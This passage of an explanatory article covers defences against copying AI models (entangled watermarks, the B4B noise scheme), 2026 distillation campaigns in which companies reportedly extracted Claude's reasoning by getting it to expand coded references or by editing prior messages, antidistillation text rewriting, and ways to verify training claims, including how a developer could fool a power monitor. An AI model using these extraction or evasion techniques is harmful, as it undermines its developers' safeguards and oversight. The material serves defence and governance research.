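Larger networks have the same weakness because they tend to handle the marked inputs with separate units. Entangling forces the model to use the same units for both kinds of input. The owner might add a small white square to pictures of the digit 1, label them "9", and train the model with this loss:

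$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l$$

SNNL, the soft nearest neighbour loss, is large when the marked pictures and the genuine 9s have overlapping representations in layer *l*, and κ sets its weight in the model's overall loss. Raising the SNNL lowers the overall loss, so the model learns to represent the two groups alike. A copier who learns to recognise a 9 from the model's answers then also picks up part of the response to the mark.

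The next table compares entangled watermarks with ordinary ones. The last two columns show how often a copy gives the owner's chosen answer to marked inputs, minus the rate for unmarked models.

| Model | Accuracy lost by entangling (points) | Ordinary mark in the copy | Entangled mark in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 9% | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 3.3 | 6% | 25% |
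| Spoken commands | 0.6 | 4% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 8% | 22% |

The average loss of 0.81 points is relative to a model with an ordinary watermark, so the total loss from marking a model may be higher. Fewer than 100 queries to the copy were enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. But the CIFAR-10 result varied by about 12 points between runs, so some copies would need many more queries. The watermark also weakens as the task gets harder, which is discouraging for anyone protecting a larger model.

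With the methods of the time, removing the mark also damaged the copy. Deleting the units that ordinary inputs rarely activate could reduce the response to below 20%, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points. Later methods work better. According to *Class-feature Watermark* (2025), entangled marks resist most removal methods but not two newer ones. One reconstructs the trigger and erases the response to it, and the other fine-tunes the model until the mark is gone. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a successor, MEA-Defender, that uses composite triggers to pass the mark on to copies more reliably, but the same two methods also remove its mark.

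### Why encoders are harder to protect

A classifier's answer may be a single label, while an encoder returns a representation of perhaps 2,048 numbers, so each query to an encoder gives a copier far more information. Because an encoder gives similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, the copier can also pay for one answer and reuse it to train on many versions.

Papernot's group examined the obvious defences, such as adding noise to the representations or truncating them, in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022). Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) report in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* that these hindered copying but also substantially harmed legitimate users. Their own defence adds noise only for users who seem to be copying. It identifies them by how much of the representation space their queries cover, because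 a copier needs samples from all over the space, while someone sorting photographs of house numbers gets representations from one small region.

The owner divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, using a hash that puts similar representations in the same bucket. For each user, the owner tracks the share *c* of buckets that the answers have reached, then adds random noise with standard deviation

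$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

With the chosen settings (λ = 10<sup>−6</sup>, α = 1 and β = 0.8), a user who has reached 30% of the buckets gets harmless noise of about 0.0002. At 76% the noise is about 0.5, enough to make a classifier built on the representations no better than guessing. In the experiments, ordinary tasks reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, and a copier using ImageNet pictures reached 80% after about 100,000.

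To stop copiers from spreading their queries over several accounts, the owner also transforms each user's representations differently, for example by shuffling or rescaling the numbers. This doesn't affect a customer who uses one account. A copier with two accounts has to send some pictures through both to work out how the two sets of representations correspond.

The next table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of classifiers built on the original encoder or on copies of it. Guessing gives 10%.

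| Who is asking | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copier, 50,000 queries | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copier, 100,000 queries | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copier, 100,000 queries over two accounts | not tested | 39.6% |
| Copier, 100,000 queries over six accounts | not tested | 26.6% |

A second account more than tripled the copy's accuracy, though that accuracy was still poor. Further accounts didn't help, because the copier used 10,000 queries on each to match it to the others. But this result depends on the fixed total of 100,000 queries. A copier who could make 50,000 queries on every account would use only a fifth of them for matching.

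B4B also can't distinguish a copier from a customer with varied needs, such as a search engine that indexes every kind of picture. A language model returns text, which has no coordinates that the owner could transform differently for each account, so a copier can pool answers from thousands of accounts without first aligning them.

### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Companies that sell access to language models now report copying on a far larger scale than in these experiments. Anthropic published a report on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, then wrote to US officials about Alibaba in June. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered the June accusation. By September, Anthropic attributed over five times as many exchanges to Alibaba. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026).

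| Company | Exchanges | Period | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with some customers who used outside coding tools |
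| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Had Claude clean up reasoning captured from Claude |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax of collecting them through a resale service run by a shell company.

The copiers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes before its final answer, because a student model learns more from it than from the answer alone. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its full reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones for a larger campaign.

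In its first report, Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Volume alone would be weaker evidence, because a busy coding agent might also reach Alibaba's peak of about 860 exchanges a day per account (nearly 3 million across more than 3,500 accounts). The campaigns stood out because coordinated accounts sent the same narrow kind of prompt tens of thousands of times.

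Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it can't establish this from its logs alone. For models with published weights, it could do so with a form of dataset inference. It would write two answers to each suspicious request, send one at random, and later check whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the sent answers than to the unsent ones.

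Other American companies report the same problem. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025 and that Google published a report on adversarial distillation in 2026. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The warning names six companies and lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. It also repeats the accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable.

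The advisory contains errors, so some caution is warranted. It dates DeepSeek's copying of other models for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 early that year. The list could be right only if it refers to later updates of R1 and V3, and in that case the dates are wrong.

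Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

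After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the state-run Global Times that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. The article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), appeared less than three months before Anthropic accused SenseTime itself. Distillation is common, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

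### What the companies changed

Anthropic now tries to trace a network of false accounts to the organisation behind it, instead of banning the accounts one at a time. It runs classifiers that look for extraction attempts, and it can require users to verify their identity if they appear to be reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve. Claude summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Editing the messages that precede Claude's reasoning is a common way to get the model to reveal it, and new API accounts have been unable to do this since Fable 5.1.

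Some of these defenses seem to work, but they can also lead copiers to target other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

No major provider has publicly reported using calibrated proof of work, entangled watermarks or B4B, and none of them is among the measures Anthropic lists. Proof of work would be hard to adapt because open-ended text has no fixed set of classes for the teachers to vote on, and few developers could afford to train 50 teachers for a frontier model. The puzzles would also have to be very demanding to deter copying. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had required a one-second puzzle, solving them all would have taken about 42,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $2,100 at five cents an hour. However,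 an attacker using a stolen credit card to avoid paying for queries would still have to solve the puzzles.

B4B comes closest to current official advice. The three agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful as training data. B4B applies the same principle, but it adds noise gradually as a measured quantity rises. A company that acts on suspicion may give bad answers to a wrongly suspected customer without telling them.

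Martindale points out that copying a model from conversations bought from third parties is harder to stop than a direct attack. The person who asked the questions may have been an ordinary user, so neither a puzzle nor an account check would have exposed the eventual copier. A defence against this has to be in the text every user receives.

### Reasoning that teaches a copy less

Researchers have been working since 2025 on generating text that is less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that changes how a model picks each token of its reasoning. It shifts the probabilities towards tokens that would increase the loss of a student trained on the text, while keeping to tokens that are likely under the original model. At the same accuracy for the original model, students trained on this reasoning did significantly worse than students trained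 on normal reasoning. A second method, DOGe, gets a similar effect by retraining the model's last layer.

Altering a model's text to hinder copying also makes it worse for customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical passages, nonsense tokens and loops, and that DOGe changes topic abruptly or repeats itself. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives cases in which the model switched language midway through an English maths problem and still got the right answer. A test that scores only final answers would miss this damage. Visible flaws also help a copier recognise and discard the altered text.

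Newer methods therefore rewrite the reasoning into fluent prose. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) builds on the observation that models' reasoning often includes self-talk, which carries little content but is hard for a student model to predict. The rewritten reasoning keeps the information useful to human readers, but training on it impaired student models with up to 32 billion weights. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) makes the presentation more complex to draw the student model's attention away from the underlying steps. The paper notes that stronger protection tends to make the language less natural.

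*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes ways to hinder copying and to mark copies. A model rewrites each reasoning trace so that a student model trained on it learns less, and a variant of the method hides a watermark that the owner can later look for in a suspect model. The rewriting harmed more capable students more, probably because they learn the corrupted patterns better. If that holds at larger scale, it would help the defence, because the laboratories in Anthropic's report train very capable students.

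Unlike a limit on accounts, the rewritten text would keep its effect if someone resold it. But a copier can rewrite it again with another model before training, which may remove both the mark and the harm. The three agencies report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

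## Checking developers' claims about training for regulators and treaties

So far, most people who have needed this kind of evidence wanted to win a dispute over a model or a dataset. A regulator would use the same tools to check whether a developer had followed a rule, and a government might use them to check whether a rival state was complying with a treaty. Both would want to know how much computation a training run used, which data went into it, and whether the deployed model is the one the developer declared.

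A verifier can use the training record to work out how much computation a developer used. Suppose a rule caps training at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a developer declares a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the cap. The verifier can count the steps in the committed log and re-run a few segments to confirm the size of the model and the batches. They also have to check the starting weights, because a developer could train a model halfway, call the result a starting point, and declare only the second half. To check the data, the verifier needs a proof-of-training-data, which still misses small additions.

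A developer can show that the deployed model is the declared one by committing to the model's weights and having the verifier later repeat a random sample of users' queries on them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer who misreports 0.1% of its records. Moonshot already offers a tool for checking whether other companies are serving its Kimi models faithfully, but Cankaya notes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that it works only because anyone can download those models and compare the answers. For a closed model, the verifier would need secure hardware or a trusted third party.

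### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combines a variant of proof-of-learning with control over chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme has three parts:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally takes a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory and stores it for an inspector to read later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to show which run produced those weights.
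3. Governments track AI chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.

Inspectors read the logged fingerprints of model weights from a random sample of chips. The developer then has to match each fingerprint to a declared training run, and the verifier checks that run by repeating segments of it. Because the fingerprints have to match exactly, the developer must either store the weights or be able to replay the run bit for bit.

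The sample can be fairly small, because the formula for randomly checking segments of a log applies to chips too. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and a developer secretly trains on 1,000 of them for a month. Inspecting 300 random chips each month gives a 95% chance of finding one that took part, provided each chip takes several fingerprints during the run. Using 100 chips for ten months instead would not lower the chance of detection. Each inspection would be less likely to find one, but the ten inspections together would again have a 95% chance.

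The next table goes through the ways a developer might cheat.

| What the developer does | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| Trains a model on registered chips without declaring it | A fingerprint that matches no declared run |
| Declares the run but names a different dataset | Re-running segments of the run |
| Declares only part of the run | Fingerprints of weights that the declared part never produced |
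| Tampers with chips so that they stop logging | Physical inspection of the chips |
| Trains on chips that nobody registered | Supply-chain records, if they are complete |
| Adds a few documents to a declared run | Probably nothing |

The first part is the hardest to introduce, because the chip's owner must be unable to replace the logging software and a foreign government must believe that the software does nothing else. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that outsiders can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect new chips with extra functions to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply.

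### The run that nobody declares

Even a perfect proof-of-learning shows only that a declared run happened as described, not that the developer did no other training. A developer could present a flawless proof for a small, legal model while training a forbidden one elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared work from searching for undeclared work, either in known data centres or in secret ones. Training logs help with the known sites if the verifier can also estimate how much computation each site did in total. The verifier can then check whether the declared runs add up to that total.

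For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 10.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the developer declares only the run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> described above, 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations are unaccounted for, more than 300 times what Gensyn used to train Open-1B. But the estimate depends heavily on how efficiently the chips ran. At 45% of top speed the unexplained amount nearly doubles, and at 35% there is none. Baker and colleagues list modelling efficiency and power use as an unsolved problem.

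### Measuring power and traffic

A power sensor can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He fitted his monitor only to the declared work, which was answering queries and sitting idle, and it flagged everything else. It detected all 188 bursts of training he had hidden among periods of declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

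This approach has an advantage over teaching a classifier to recognise training, because a classifier can miss training that is disguised in a way it hasn't learned. Kimpson cites an earlier classifier that reached 98% accuracy but detected only 43% of training under one such disguise.

The monitor is vulnerable to tampering with the recordings of declared work used to set it up. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a second set of recordings would exceed it. When he added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches in that set, training made up 5% of the set, so the threshold rose. The monitor then missed one of the disguised training runs completely and raised no alarms on declared work. Testing it with a known training job didn't reveal the fault, because it still detected undisguised training. A developer could therefore hide a disguised run by cheating for 90 seconds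 during set-up, so inspectors would have to control what the chip runs while they record.

These are good results for a cheap sensor, but they come from one chip, a small model with 168 million weights, and an operator who didn't adapt to the monitor. The monitor separates training from other work, so at a site that is allowed to train, it couldn't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one.

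Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring network traffic instead, with devices on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The devices would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it against the declared work. The devices would also rewrite packet headers and adjust timing, since a developer could hide messages in either. An optical splitter would let the developer see everything sent to the verifier. The scheme wouldn't stop secret training inside the data centre, but it should stop the developer from getting a useful model out over the network.

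None of these devices helps with a data centre that nobody has found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2025), describes a registry of chip owners and locations that sellers would have to update with every sale. Such a registry would be missing many chips from the start. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. If a tenth of those were H100s in one place, they could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in less than a month.

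Finding hidden sites depends mostly on intelligence agencies, satellites and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff the easiest measures to introduce, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared sites, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

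### What the verifier gets to see

To re-run part of a training run, a verifier needs the weights, the data and the code. If the verifier works for a rival state, the developer would be giving that state the model the treaty covers. Even a domestic regulator that held them would become an attractive target for thieves.

Shavit proposes a computing cluster that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues describe a version in which the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The developer sends in encrypted data, the machines compare it with earlier commitments and run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the centre. The verifier can also keep its tests secret.

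Such a centre needn't be enormous, since 1,000 H100s at 40% efficiency could repeat 1% of Llama 3.1's training in about 11 days. Guarding the centre would be much harder than equipping it, because it would handle every party's most valuable secrets in one building. Cankaya reports that participants at a workshop on treaty verification saw the transfer of confidential material into such a facility, and its physical security, as a key challenge. Secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs could let each party keep its material on its own premises, but secure chips require trust in their manufacturer and zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow for frontier training.

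A treaty also depends on how much inspection countries will accept. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) recalls that in early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

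Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by checking only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which protects universities and small companies. But Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If developers can do this, verifiers will have to check small sites too.

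### How ready the tools are

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem, along with verifying training data and chip use. They call many of the tools they discuss "hypothetical and speculative". Proof-of-learning has been particularly hard to scale to frontier models and to make robust against forgery. Later experiments have made progress on both problems but solved neither. Outsiders can replay all of Open-1B's training, but Open-1B is far smaller than frontier models. Detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs is still an open challenge, according to Baker and colleagues.

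Harack and colleagues think states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. They concede that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and speed of the network-based approach, and that nothing will happen without political will. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, claiming that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. So far, that is true only of computations much smaller than a frontier training run.

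One objection is that a determined state would get round the tools. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect the on-chip and off-chip measures to be "circumventable" until research makes substantial progress. Cankaya, who builds such devices, describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. The roughly 40 people at the workshop he reports on disagreed about whether working tools would change leaders' minds. One argument that they wouldn't was that governments currently see more to gain from speeding up AI.

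Neither camp thinks the technical measures would hold up against a rival state today, and they differ mainly over how quickly money and political attention will arrive. Some of that attention came in July 2026, when leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by Chinese and Western researchers in November, says only that the available mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

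Reliable cost figures are scarce. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their network device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still provide the most specific estimate for a frontier model, but they based it on a design that had not been built.

A few pilots are under way. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a system that taps the network of a rack of H200s and recomputes the declared work. Amodo also hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. Lucid's project is more informative for a regulator than Amodo's because that team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's account of both projects includes no results.

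### What the law requires now

Current disclosure laws require very little compared with these plans. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

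The European Commission's template for public summaries of training data covers the types and amounts of data, the sources, and any synthetic data. The Commission describes it as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template calls for narrative rather than technical detail, partly to protect trade secrets, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission won't audit the content behind the summaries, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

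The AI Office can request documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, as Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. It could therefore ask to see a training log, but the duty to publish a summary doesn't require developers to keep a log that anyone could re-run.

A similar California law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. For systems released since January 2022, developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites, covering 12 categories of information (Goodwin, 2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) called the statute "modest on its face".

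In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected an opinion before the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with the law.

Neither law requires proof. A developer that leaves a pirated library out of its summary breaks the rules, but nothing in the summary would reveal the omission. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states more generally that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight. South Korea's ministry already demands more in its model contest, where outside specialists read the entrants' training logs.

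Lawmakers could, at little expense, usefully require developers to publish a dated commitment to their data and checkpoints along with the summary. The commitment would reveal nothing by itself, but a court or regulator could later hold the developer to it. Developers of models released in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. They can write one years after training, but they can't go back and record the training run.
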